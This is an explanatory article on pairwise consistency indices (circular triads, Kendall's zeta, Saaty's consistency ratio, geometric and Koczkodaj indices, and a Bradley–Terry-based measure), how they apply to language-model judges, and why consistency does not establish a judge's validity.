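# What pairwise consistency indices can and cannot tell overseers about judge quality

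## What is a pairwise consistency index, and why compute one for an AI judge?

A pairwise consistency index measures how far a set of comparisons, each between two items, contradicts itself. Statisticians devised the first one in 1940 for human judges. From the 1970s onwards, operations researchers built a second family for management and policy decisions. In the past few years, researchers have begun to count the same contradictions in language models' verdicts.

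*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical case. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, read an instruction and two models' answers to it, then picked the better answer. Across AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions, it favoured Qwen1.5-72B's answers over Yi-34B's, Yi-34B's over Claude 3 Opus's, and Claude 3 Opus's over Qwen1.5-72B's. No ranking of the three models fits these verdicts, because each model lost to one of the others. This cycle appeared when the judge was called once per pair, with the two answers in random order. When Xu and colleagues had it compare every pair twice in each order and averaged the results, no cycle remained among the 20 models they studied.

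Averaging a model's answers does not always make its preferences consistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B which of two people a runaway car should hit, varying the order and the wording. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

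An overseer, the person or team accountable for whether a judge's verdicts are good enough to use, would want to know how common such circles are and how much they matter. Consistency indices measure only how common they are.

### Circles and ratios

Suppose a judge compares three answers, A, B and C, two at a time. Its verdicts are transitive if it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, and likewise for any other ordering of the three. A set of verdicts with one winner for every pair is called a tournament. Three answers allow eight tournaments, since each of the three comparisons can go either way. Six of these match the six possible rankings, with one answer winning twice, one winning once and one never winning. In the other two, every answer wins exactly once, and the verdicts form a circular triad. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would therefore have a one in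 four chance of producing a circular triad.

Larger tournaments contain many triples (ten items make 120), and the cycle rate is the share of them that are circular triads. Checking only triples is enough to detect whether a tournament has any circle, because every longer circle has a circular triad among its items. Say A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do.

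Ties complicate the count. A judge that calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C also violates transitivity, although its preferences don't form a cycle. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, and Xu and colleagues both count such cases as violations. For three models of similar strength, Xu and colleagues found non-transitive verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo on 2.9% of instructions when they counted every preference, however slight, and on 8.5% when they treated near-even preferences as ties.

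All of this concerns ordinal consistency, which means only that the verdicts contain no cycles. Some methods also ask the judge how many times better A is than B. The answers go into a pairwise comparison matrix, where each entry records how many times better the row's item is than the column's, and the entry for the reverse comparison is the reciprocal.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
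| B | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

This matrix has cardinal consistency because its ratios multiply correctly. The judge rates A twice as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A six times as good as C. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013), in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, write the condition as *a*<sub>ik</sub> = *a*<sub>ij</sub> × *a*<sub>jk</sub> for any items i, j and k. When it holds, a single set of weights, called the priority vector, reproduces every entry. Here the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the judge's 6 were a 4, the verdicts would still rank A above B above C, so they would remain ordinally consistent, but no set of weights could reproduce all three ratios. If the judge had instead rated C twice as good as A, both kinds of consistency would have failed. Cardinal consistency is the stricter condition because it rules out all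 circular rankings, and a judge can fail it without producing one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Real judges are not fixed tables. Asked again, they may answer differently, and a model of their verdicts has to deal in chances. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}} = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}, \qquad \text{where } w_i = e^{\theta_i}$$

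Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the second form in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the idea to Zermelo, who had used it for chess in 1929. Bradley's own interest came from taste tests and similar sensory work. In a close pair, the two items are nearly equal in quality and each wins about half the time. In a far pair, they differ greatly in quality and the better one almost always wins.

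With the weights from the matrix above, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 3/4 and A beats C with probability 6/7. The odds are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, so they multiply just as the ratios do in a cardinally consistent matrix. The underlying order is definite (A, then B, then C), but if the judge draws each verdict independently, the chance of a circular triad is still (2/3 × 3/4 × 1/7) + (1/3 × 1/4 × 6/7), or one in seven. One circular triad is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no coherent ordering.

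Overseers can also use the model to spot contradictions too mild to produce a circle. In the more careful version of their experiment, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's (a win rate of 0.50) and GPT-4o's answers ahead of Claude 3 Opus's (0.68). From these two rates, the model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Claude 3 Opus will be 0.68, but the observed rate was 0.72.

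### What pipelines do with verdicts

An AI feedback pipeline uses a model's verdicts on other models' outputs to rank, filter or train models. Each use depends at some point on those verdicts being transitive.

Rankings depend most visibly on consistent pairwise judgments. AlpacaEval saves effort by comparing every model with one fixed baseline and sorting by win rate. In the circle from the opening, using Yi-34B as the baseline puts Qwen1.5-72B first and Claude 3 Opus last, while using Qwen1.5-72B as the baseline puts Claude 3 Opus first and Yi-34B last. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models held the same rank in all 20 lists, even though their protocol had removed outright circles between models.

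Filtering means discarding some verdicts or answers and training on the rest. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 language models, looked for circles among the verdicts on each question, and discarded the verdicts that prevented a consistent ranking. This removed about a fifth of the data, and they trained a smaller judge on the rest.

A judge's verdicts can be used in training in two ways. They can train a reward model, which learns to give any single answer a score. Reward models conventionally use Bradley–Terry, as Chawla and colleagues note. One score per answer cannot represent a circle, so the fitted scores cannot match every verdict in it. The verdicts can also determine rewards directly. In *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model under training writes several answers to a prompt, a judge compares every pair,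 and each answer is rewarded according to its record against the others. The paper names Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the leading models whose training relies on pairwise judging. If three answers form a circle, each has one win and one loss, so a reward based on win rate does not distinguish between them.

### Why an index is attractive

Overseers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with correct answers, but open-ended writing often has none. Human labels can substitute, but they cost money and annotators often disagree. Yu and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 65.7% between human annotators. Meanwhile, *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that take pairwise verdicts from a single model implicitly assume that the model is reliable and consistent.

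An overseer can check the consistency part of that assumption from the verdicts alone. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) present this as the central appeal of the coefficient of consistency, ζ, which runs from 0 for the most circular tournament possible to 1 for a tournament with no circles. They studied language models that rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Someone running such a system gets a ranking but has no obvious way to tell whether it is any good. Computing ζ requires no ground truth, and no further comparisons if every pair has already been compared. A full tournament of 30 cases needs 435 verdicts, which a language model can supply cheaply. Liu and colleagues promote their own cycle measure as "label-free" for similar reasons.

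### From taste panels to language models

ζ is much older than the systems it now serves. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced it in 1940 as a test of judges. Iida (2009), in *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix*, places the test in sensory evaluation, where a taster picks a winner from each pair of samples. Its logic was that more circles meant a less reliable judge. But Kendall did not think every circle was a mistake. In a later paper Kendall observed that preference may involve several factors at once, and that one reason for using paired comparisons, instead of asking for a ranking outright, is to give such effects a chance to show themselves.

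The second family of indices came from Thomas Saaty, who in 1977 set out the mathematics of the analytic hierarchy process, a method for decisions with several criteria. A decision maker states how many times more important one criterion or option is than another, and the method turns the resulting matrix into a priority vector. Saaty's consistency ratio compares the contradictions in that matrix with those in randomly filled ones, and as a rule of thumb he accepted ratios up to about 10%. *Tournaments, transitivity and pairwise comparison matrices* (1998) notes that decision makers are usually advised to guard against circles, but that the analytic hierarchy process does not rule them out. Iida later applied the 1940 test to Saaty's matrices.

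Researchers have revived both ideas for language-model judges. Pokharel and colleagues use the ordinal one, computing Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient unchanged. Xu and colleagues use the cardinal one when they check whether win rates fit together, applying to odds the test Saaty applied to ratios. The newer studies have not settled on a common unit, however. Liu and colleagues report at least one circle in 5.0% of prompts for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with four answers per prompt. Yu and colleagues report 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but they count the share of answers that belong to a group linked by circular preferences, and they use larger sets of answers and include ties. Because the measures differ, these figures do not show that Qwen2.5-Max is a worse judge than the other two.

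The old and new work both treat consistency as a sign of a good judge. According to Brunelli and Fedrizzi, their field assumes that the more rational the comparisons are, the more likely it is that the person making them is "a good expert with a deep insight into the problem" and is paying attention. On this view, very intransitive comparisons suggest that the person isn't competent enough to tell the options apart. This is plausible for a person filling in a matrix by hand, but less obviously so for a language model, which may have easy ways of being consistent that have nothing to do with insight.

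### Consistency, repeatability and validity

A judge's consistency, repeatability and validity are easy to confuse. Consistency is whether one set of verdicts fits a single order. Repeatability is how closely the judge's verdicts or ranking match when it repeats the exercise. Validity is how well the verdicts match what the overseer wants judged.

Pokharel and colleagues use two hypothetical procedures to distinguish consistency from repeatability. The first shuffles the candidates at random and then answers every comparison according to that order. Its answers never contradict each other, but its ranking is worthless because the next run will give a different one. The second always produces the same ranking, but its pairwise verdicts contain many cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. In tests of actual models on four sets of housing and triage cases, a Llama model with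 8 billion parameters was the most consistent of three judges on every set. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the most repeatable rankings on every set but was the least consistent on three of them.

Liu and colleagues blur this distinction somewhat by treating the frequency of circles as a measure of "stochastic stability", because they assume that circles come mainly from random error. A judge that returned the same circle on every run would score badly on their measure even though it was perfectly stable.

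A judge can be consistent and repeatable without being valid. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, with a ζ of 1, because lengths form an order. It is also repeatable, because lengths do not change between runs. Its verdicts may still be useless if the overseer wanted it to judge accuracy. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their own diagnostics cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

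A version of this problem arose earlier in operations research. In *New results on inconsistency indices*, Grzybowski (2015) complained that users of the indices took their meaning for granted, and he distinguished three notions. The inconsistency of the matrix, which an index calculates, is its distance from a cardinally consistent matrix. The trustworthiness of the judge depends on the number and size of the judge's errors. The usefulness of the matrix is how well one can estimate the true priority vector from it. An index does not directly measure trustworthiness, which mostly matters to an overseer choosing between judges, or usefulness, which matters to one who needs a ranking or a reward.

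Grzybowski showed with a small example that a more inconsistent matrix can give more accurate weights. He took four options with true weights 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10, and a decision maker who misjudged two of the six ratios between them. Saaty's method gave weights that were off by 0.034 on average and put the second and third options in the wrong order. He then had the decision maker misjudge a third ratio, which made the matrix more inconsistent. The extra mistake happened to offset the earlier ones, so the average error fell to 0.026 and the second and third options returned to their correct order.

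## How are the main indices computed, and do they agree with each other?

Grzybowski described inconsistency as a matrix's distance from a consistent one, but researchers in his field have never agreed on how to measure that distance. Pant, Kumar and Mazurek (2024) report in *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* that the fullest catalogue lists more than 25 indices. An overseer needs only a few of them, and which ones apply depends first on whether the judge returns a winner for each pair, a ratio, or a probability.

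### Winners only: counting circles

When the judge only picks winners, the number of circular triads follows from how many comparisons each item won. In a triple without a circle, exactly one item beats the other two. In a circular triad, no item does. An item with *s* wins beats both members of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 pairs, so adding this up over all items counts every triple without a circle. The remaining triples are circular:

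$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Here *n* is the number of items and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the number of wins for item *i*. Circles are most numerous when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. With an odd number of items, every item can win exactly half its comparisons. With an even number it cannot, so the maximum has two forms, which Pokharel and colleagues give along with the coefficient of consistency:

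$$T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & n \text{ odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & n \text{ even} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Suppose a judge compares five answers and returns these verdicts:

| Answer | Beats | Wins | Pairs in which it beats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Five items form ten triples. The last column adds up to 7, which leaves 10 − 7 = 3 circular triples. The maximum for five items is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so ζ is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The cycle rate is 3/10. Listing the triples confirms the count. The circular ones are A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E, and all three include E's win over A.

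Apart from that one win, the verdicts fit the order A, B, C, D, E perfectly. If the odd verdict had been C over A instead, there would have been one circle and ζ would have been 0.8. If it had been B over A, there would have been no circle, because the verdicts would fit the order B, A, C, D, E. One reversed verdict can therefore lower ζ by between 0 and 0.6, depending on how far apart the two items are in the order. Because ζ is calculated from the number of circular triples, it is a poor guide to the number of mistaken verdicts.

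The formula requires only a league table, but a league table does not show which triples are circular. To find them, the overseer has to check the individual verdicts.

Often the judge has not compared every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show how to estimate ζ anyway. The overseer takes the triples in which the judge has compared all three pairs, finds the cycle rate *r* among them, and converts it:

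$$\zeta = 1 - r \times \binom{n}{3} \Big/ T_{\max}$$

The conversion factor is 2 for five items and changes with *n*. If the overseer has the judge compare each pair with probability one half, about one triple in eight is complete. For 30 items, that leaves roughly 500 of the 4,060 triples. The estimate is unbiased only if the choice of pairs is independent of the verdicts. Some schemes save money by matching items of similar strength, as Xu and colleagues do in their proposed tournament format for leaderboards. Triples from such a scheme would contain too many close pairs to represent the whole tournament.

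### Ratios: Saaty, the geometric index and Koczkodaj

The judge in the earlier example rated A twice as good as B and B three times as good as C, but A only four times as good as C. The main indices measure how inconsistent such ratios are.

Saaty's answer starts from a property of consistent matrices. Multiply a consistent matrix by its own priority vector, and every weight comes out exactly *n* times as large. An inconsistent matrix also has one set of positive weights that it enlarges by a common factor, but that factor, its largest eigenvalue λ<sub>max</sub>, is always greater than *n*. Saaty's consistency index (CI) is the excess, divided by *n* − 1, and the consistency ratio (CR) divides CI by the random index (RI), its average over randomly filled matrices:

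$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1} \qquad\qquad CR = \frac{CI}{RI}$$

Finding λ<sub>max</sub> usually takes a computer, but for three items there is a short formula, which appears in Çoban (2023), in *Analysis of Consistency Indices of Pairwise Comparison Methods*:

$$\lambda_{\max} = 1 + t + \frac{1}{t}, \qquad t = \sqrt[3]{\frac{a_{13}}{a_{12}\,a_{23}}}$$

In the example, *t* is the cube root of 4/6, or 0.874. This gives λ<sub>max</sub> = 3.018 and CI = 0.009. Saaty put RI for three items at 0.58, so CR is about 0.016, far below his 10% limit. His RI is slightly uncertain because he estimated it from 500 random matrices. His scale has 17 values from 1/9 to 9, so only 4,913 three-item matrices are possible. Çoban averaged CI over all of them and got 0.524. Using that figure would raise every three-item CR by about a tenth.

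The geometric consistency index (GCI), which Crawford and Williams proposed in 1985 and Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez refined in 2003, compares the judge's ratios with the ratios that a fitted priority vector implies. Each item's weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is the geometric mean of its row in the matrix. Then:

$$GCI = \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{i<j} \ln^2\!\left(a_{ij}\,\frac{w_j}{w_i}\right)$$

Because GCI uses logarithms, a ratio that is double the fitted value counts the same as one that is half of it. In the example, the judge gave ratios of 2, 3 and 4, while the fitted weights imply 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58. Each differs by a factor of about 1.14, which gives a GCI of 0.055.

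Waldemar Koczkodaj proposed a different kind of index in 1993. For each triple, it compares the direct ratio with the indirect one, here 4 with 6, and takes the smaller of the two relative errors. The index for the whole matrix is the largest value found in any triple:

$$K = \max_{\text{triples}}\; \min\left\{\,|1 - x|,\; |1 - 1/x|\,\right\}, \qquad x = \frac{\text{direct ratio}}{\text{indirect ratio}}$$

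The errors in the example are 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 and 6/4 − 1 = 0.50, so *K* = 0.33. *K* always lies between 0 and 1. Calculating it also identifies the worst triple, so the overseer knows which three comparisons to ask again, whereas CI and GCI give only a total. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (Mazurek, 2017) distinguishes most indices, which capture an average and respond to every comparison, from Koczkodaj's, which captures the extreme and ignores any change outside the worst triple. Mazurek suggests a weighted mix of the two types, with the user choosing the weight.

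### Probabilities from a language model

A language model judge assigns probabilities to the tokens that stand for the two answers, which give more detail than the winner alone. Xu and colleagues treat these probabilities as a win rate for that pair on that instruction, and derive two measures from the win rates.

The simpler index is the percentage of instructions on which the three preferences break transitivity. Xu and colleagues count a win rate from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie, so each comparison can be a win, a loss or a tie, which gives 27 possible patterns. Fourteen of them break transitivity, but only two are full cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The drawback is that the index counts mild and severe violations equally. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a win rate of 0.49 for A against C counts the same as a rate of 0, which is a flat contradiction.

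Their second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), is designed to capture the degree. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each win rate from the other two. The first step is to turn the win rate φ for each pair into a difference in strength:

$$s_{AB} = \ln\frac{\varphi_{AB}}{1-\varphi_{AB}}$$

If strengths fit on one scale, A's lead over B must equal A's lead over C minus B's lead over C. The predicted win rate for A against B is therefore:

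$$\hat{\varphi}_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{AC} - s_{BC})}}$$

(The paper prints this formula with the opposite sign in the exponent, which contradicts its definition of the model.) Xu and colleagues predict the rates for the other two pairs in the same way. They then measure the gap between each observed and predicted rate with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, which is zero when the distributions are identical. SNTD is the average of the three divergences.

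Unlike the ratio indices, SNTD converts its three predictions from log-odds back into probabilities. The three errors are always equal in size in log-odds, but the conversion shrinks them near 0 and 1. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with a probability of 0.75 each time, the predicted probability is 0.50 for A over B, a gap of 0.25, and 0.90 for A over C, a gap of only 0.15.

### A circle that passes and a ranking that fails

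Two small matrices show how much these measures can disagree. The first contains a cycle, because the judge rates A 1.2 times as good as B, B 1.2 times as good as C, and C 1.2 times as good as A. The second gives a clear ranking of A, then B, then C, because the judge rates A three times as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A three times as good as C.

For the circle, *a*<sub>13</sub> is 1/1.2, so *t* is the cube root of 1/1.2³, which is 1/1.2. This gives λ<sub>max</sub> = 1 + 0.833 + 1.2 = 3.033 and CI = 0.0167. For the ranking, *t* is the cube root of 3/9, or 0.693, so λ<sub>max</sub> = 1 + 0.693 + 1.442 = 3.136 and CI = 0.068. Dividing each CI by 0.58 gives the consistency ratios in the table.

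| Index | Circle, each step 1.2 | Ranking, every ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ζ | 0 | 1 |
| Consistency ratio | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Geometric consistency index | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Koczkodaj's index | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| SNTD, with ratios read as odds and natural logarithms | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Barzilai's relative error | 1 | 0.11 |

The circle passes Saaty's 10% rule despite having the lowest possible ζ, while the ranking fails it despite having a perfect ζ. Both would fail under Koczkodaj's proposed limit of 1/3.

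This happens because the ratio indices measure how far the product of the ratios around a loop is from 1. In the circle, each ratio is 1.2, so the product is 1.2³ = 1.73. In the ranking, the indirect ratio is 9 and the direct one is 3, so the product is out by a factor of 3. For three items, CI, GCI and *K* all depend only on the size of this error, so they always put two matrices in the same order. A mild circle is close to a matrix of ties, which is perfectly consistent.

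A circle with three equal steps passes if each step is at most about 1.4. On Saaty's original scale of whole numbers and their reciprocals, the smallest preference is 2, and a circle of 2s has a CR of 0.43, so a person using that scale cannot produce a passing circle with only three items. A language model that returns probabilities easily can, since odds of 1.2 to 1 are a win rate of just 0.545. That rate falls outside the tie band, so the hard measure of Xu and colleagues would count the circle as a violation, while their soft measure would give it less than a third of the ranking's score.

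A judge can produce the failing ranking just as easily, by answering "moderately better" to all three questions on a scale where that phrase counts as 3. If the scale's designer had chosen 2, the same answers would have had a CR of 0.05 and passed.

Barzilai's relative error (1998), in the last row of the table, reverses the result of the four rows above it. It is the share of the variation in the logarithms of the ratios that no priority vector can explain, much like unexplained variance in a regression. A symmetrical circle gives all three items equal weights, which explain none of the variation, so the error is 1, its highest possible value, however slight the preferences. The ranking's error is small because weights explain most of its variation.

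### How much the indices agree

Some indices are the same measurement in different units. *A note on the proportionality between some consistency indices in the AHP* (Brunelli, Critch and Fedrizzi, 2010) proves this for two pairs. One pair is Peláez and Lamata's index and *c*<sub>3</sub>, a coefficient of the matrix's characteristic polynomial. Peláez and Lamata's index is the average of *x* + 1/*x* − 2 over triples, where *x* is the direct ratio in a triple divided by the indirect one. Multiplying this average by minus the number of triples gives *c*<sub>3</sub>.

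The other pair is GCI and ρ, an index that Fedrizzi and colleagues built for preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. ρ is always the same multiple of GCI, about 0.155. The proof is less obvious for this pair because GCI relies on fitted weights and ρ does not. It also implies that GCI is one third of the average, over all triples, of the squared logarithm of the triple's error. GCI is therefore an average over triples, like the cycle rate. Brunelli and colleagues conclude that two proportional indices are not independent evidence, so an overseer who reports both has no more evidence than one who reports either alone.

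Other indices are correlated but not proportional. Çoban generated 30,000 random matrices of each size and computed 14 indices for each matrix. For matrices comparing four to nine items, CI and GCI had a correlation of at least 0.99. CI and Koczkodaj's index had a correlation of only 0.60 to 0.70.

Çoban's figures also show how much the choice between an average and a maximum matters on its own. Grzybowski's index, one of the 14, scores each triple exactly as Koczkodaj's does but takes the mean instead of the maximum. The correlation between the two was between 0.75 and 0.81 for matrices of those sizes. The random matrices probably exaggerate the gap, though. Almost every random matrix contains at least one very inconsistent triple, so Koczkodaj's index averaged 0.93 for four items and 0.998 for nine, which leaves little room for it to vary. Real judges are much more consistent than random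 numbers, so the indices might agree more or less on their matrices.

*Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2015) compares two constructed matrices, one with a single stray entry and one in which every triple is inconsistent. With five items, the judge in the first matrix calls every pair equal except one, which it rates 2.1 to 1. Only three of the ten triples contain that pair, and the other seven are consistent. In the second matrix, 1s and 2s alternate so that all ten triples are off by a factor of 2. The first matrix is slightly more inconsistent by Koczkodaj's index (0.52 against 0.50), but the second is almost three times as inconsistent by GCI (0.160 against 0.055).

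Brunelli also simulated 2,000 random six-item matrices and computed Barzilai's relative error and an index by Gass and Rapcsák for each. Two of the matrices were extremely inconsistent on one index and nearly consistent on the other.

Researchers disagree about whether the stray-entry example counts against CI. Koczkodaj and Szwarc pointed out in 2014 that if a judge rates one pair absurdly and calls all other pairs equal, CI falls towards zero as the number of items grows, no matter how absurd the one rating is. They took this as proof that CI is unsound. Koczkodaj's index stays the same however many items are added. Brunelli replied with the example of a student who gets one dreadful grade followed by an endless run of excellent ones. Most schools would average her grades and let her recover, and many people would find that fair. He added that one bad entry distorts the priority vector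 less and less as the matrix grows, just as one bad observation matters less in a large sample.

Each side is right for a different purpose. With 30 answers, one bad comparison affects only 28 of 4,060 triples and will hardly change a ranking, so an average is a fair summary. But if an overseer wants to find a faulty verdict before training on it, an average will hide it.

### Five axioms, and then more

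If indices disagree, which should an overseer believe? One approach is to write down what any reasonable index must do and discard those that don't do it. Brunelli and Fedrizzi proposed five axioms, which in words are:

1. All perfectly consistent matrices get the same value, and no other matrix gets it.
2. Listing the items in a different order does not change the value.
3. Making every preference more extreme, by raising all the ratios to the same power above 1, cannot lower the inconsistency.
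4. If one entry of a consistent matrix moves away from its consistent value, the inconsistency cannot fall as the entry moves further.
5. The value changes continuously, so a tiny change in one ratio never makes it jump.

Several published indices fail these seemingly easy requirements. Brunelli and Fedrizzi established most of the results below, and Mazurek added the proofs for Koczkodaj's index.

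| Index | What it measures | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Saaty's CI | Excess of λ<sub>max</sub> over *n* | None |
| GCI | Gaps between stated and fitted ratios, in logarithms | None |
| Peláez and Lamata | Average error over triples | None |
| Koczkodaj | Error of the worst triple | None |
| Golden and Wang | Gaps between the matrix's rescaled columns and the weights | 3 (4 unproved) |
| Stein and Mizzi's harmonic index | How far the columns are from being proportional | 3 |
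| Barzilai's relative error | Share of variation that the weights leave unexplained | 4 and 5 |
| Ramík and Korviny | Largest gap between a stated and a fitted ratio | 4 (3 unproved) |

The failures can be serious enough for an index to fall as inconsistency grows. In one four-item matrix, the contradictions grow as preferences become more extreme, but the harmonic index rises only at first and then falls back towards perfect consistency. In a similar example, Golden and Wang's index falls to zero when the weights are calculated from geometric means. Brunelli and Fedrizzi tested Ramík and Korviny's index by changing an entry of 1/9 in a consistent matrix. Changing it to 2 gave a lower inconsistency than changing it to 0.5, even though 2 is further from the correct value.

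SNTD is too recent to appear in this literature, but it would fail the third axiom if win odds were treated as the ratios. For example, with odds of 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 8 for A over C, SNTD is about 0.010. Raising all three odds to the tenth power lowers it to below 0.001, because every observed and predicted win rate is then close to 1. A low SNTD can therefore mean that a single set of strengths explains the judge's preferences, or only that its win rates are close to 0 or 1.

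Barzilai's relative error fails the fifth axiom because it can jump between almost identical matrices. It is 1 for a circle with steps of 1.001 but 0 for a matrix of ties, because the index counts a circle as inconsistent however small its steps are. Pant and colleagues report a result by Brunelli that makes precise the trade-off between counting every circle and avoiding such jumps. He proved that no index can satisfy the first and fifth axioms along with a further axiom, under which a matrix with more intransitive triples must never count as less inconsistent than a matrix with fewer.

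The two three-item matrices show why. As the circle's steps shrink from 1.2 towards 1, its matrix approaches a set of ties, which is perfectly consistent, so a continuous index must approach its value for perfect consistency. The index value of the ranking with three 3s stays a fixed distance away, so the circle must eventually count as less inconsistent than the ranking. The same happens with any continuous index that reserves one value for perfect consistency, not only with Saaty's formula and its 10% limit. An overseer who cares about circles therefore has to count them separately.

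Researchers have kept adding to the list:

- **Inversion.** Brunelli and Fedrizzi later required that reversing every preference leave the value unchanged.
- **An upper limit.** Mazurek argued that a value such as 984,669 means little unless the index has a maximum. CI, GCI and the Peláez–Lamata index have none, while Koczkodaj's index does.
- **Parts and wholes.** Koczkodaj and Urban required in 2018 that a matrix be at least as inconsistent as any smaller matrix within it. CI fails this. So would the cycle rate: add to a three-item circle a fourth item that loses to all the others, and the rate drops from 100% to 25%.

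Csató (2016), in *Characterization of an inconsistency ranking for pairwise comparison matrices*, found six axioms that together single out the ordering of matrices given by Koczkodaj's index. Four of them determine how to order individual triples, and the other two extend that order to larger matrices. The result depends mostly on a condition called reducibility, which requires some triple to be exactly as inconsistent as the whole matrix. This condition rules out averaging, so anyone who sides with Laura will reject it. Csató writes that his result "does not argue against the application of other inconsistency indices". Pant and colleagues count only one axiom in common between his six and the original five, and conclude that after almost a decade of debate nobody can say which system or index is best.

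None of the axioms in the competing lists concerns whether the judgments are correct. They all concern how the entries of a matrix relate to each other, or how the index responds when they change. The first axiom requires every consistent matrix to get the same perfect value, whether or not its judgments are correct. A judge can rank five answers in any of 120 orders and get that value if its ratios multiply properly, even if the order is exactly wrong. The inversion axiom extends this to inconsistent judges, since reversing every verdict must leave the index unchanged. ζ has the same property, because a circular set of preferences is still circular when every verdict is reversed.

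## What counts as too inconsistent?

A consistency ratio of 0.05 or a ζ of 0.6 means little without a limit on what is acceptable, and none of the axioms sets one. For pairwise comparison matrices, most people use Saaty's limit of 10%. Cycle rates have no customary limit, but a natural baseline is the rate for a judge that tosses a coin for every pair. Both approaches compare a judge with chance, which is a low standard.

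### Saaty's one tenth

Saaty first recommended accepting a matrix if its consistency index (CI) was at most 0.1 and repeating the comparisons otherwise. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) points out that this limit had no theoretical basis. It was also unclear whether one limit could suit matrices of every size, so Saaty divided CI by the random index (RI) to get the consistency ratio (CR), and kept 0.1 as the limit.

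RI is the average CI of many randomly generated matrices. For each matrix, a computer fills the entries above the diagonal with random draws from Saaty's 17 values, which run from 1/9 to 9, and puts the reciprocals below. The table gives Saaty's figures and later, more precise ones. The later figure for three items is Çoban's, and the other later figures appear in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston and Csató, 2021).

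| Items | Saaty's RI | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.524 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.109 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1.249 |
| 7 | 1.32 | 1.341 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 1.404 |
| 9 | 1.45 | 1.451 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.486 |

Because RI first exceeds 1 at five items, Saaty's change made the limit stricter for three or four items and looser for five or more. The highest acceptable CI fell from 0.1 to 0.058 for three items and rose to 0.145 for nine.

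RI also depends on the scale. For three items there is no need to simulate it, because the formula for λ<sub>max</sub> leads to a simple result:

$$RI_3 = m^3 - 1$$

Here *m* is the average cube root of the values on the scale. For Saaty's 17 values, *m* is 1.151 and RI is 0.524, which matches Çoban's figure. If the scale stopped at 5, *m* would be 1.078 and RI would be 0.25.

Suppose a judge rates A equal to B, B equal to C, and A twice as good as C. These answers give a consistency index (CI) of 0.027. Their consistency ratio (CR) is 0.05 on the scale that stops at 9, so they pass, but 0.11 on the scale that stops at 5, so they fail.

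Comparion's *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for users of a decision-making program, gives Saaty's reasoning for the one-tenth threshold. Consistency matters, but people must tolerate some inconsistency to learn new things. Saaty proposed that we should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent, which gives roughly 10%. A similar page, Decision Lens' *What is the impact of inconsistency*, adds that people who could never change their minds would be afraid of new ideas.

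This is a good argument for tolerating some inconsistency, but it doesn't favour 10% over 5% or 15%. In practice the limit has varied. Sato and Tan's *Inconsistency Indices in Pairwise Comparisons* cites one study that discarded matrices with a CR above 0.15 and another that discarded those above 0.1. Saaty later lowered the limit to 5% for three items and 8% for four, while Decision Lens gives 9% for four.

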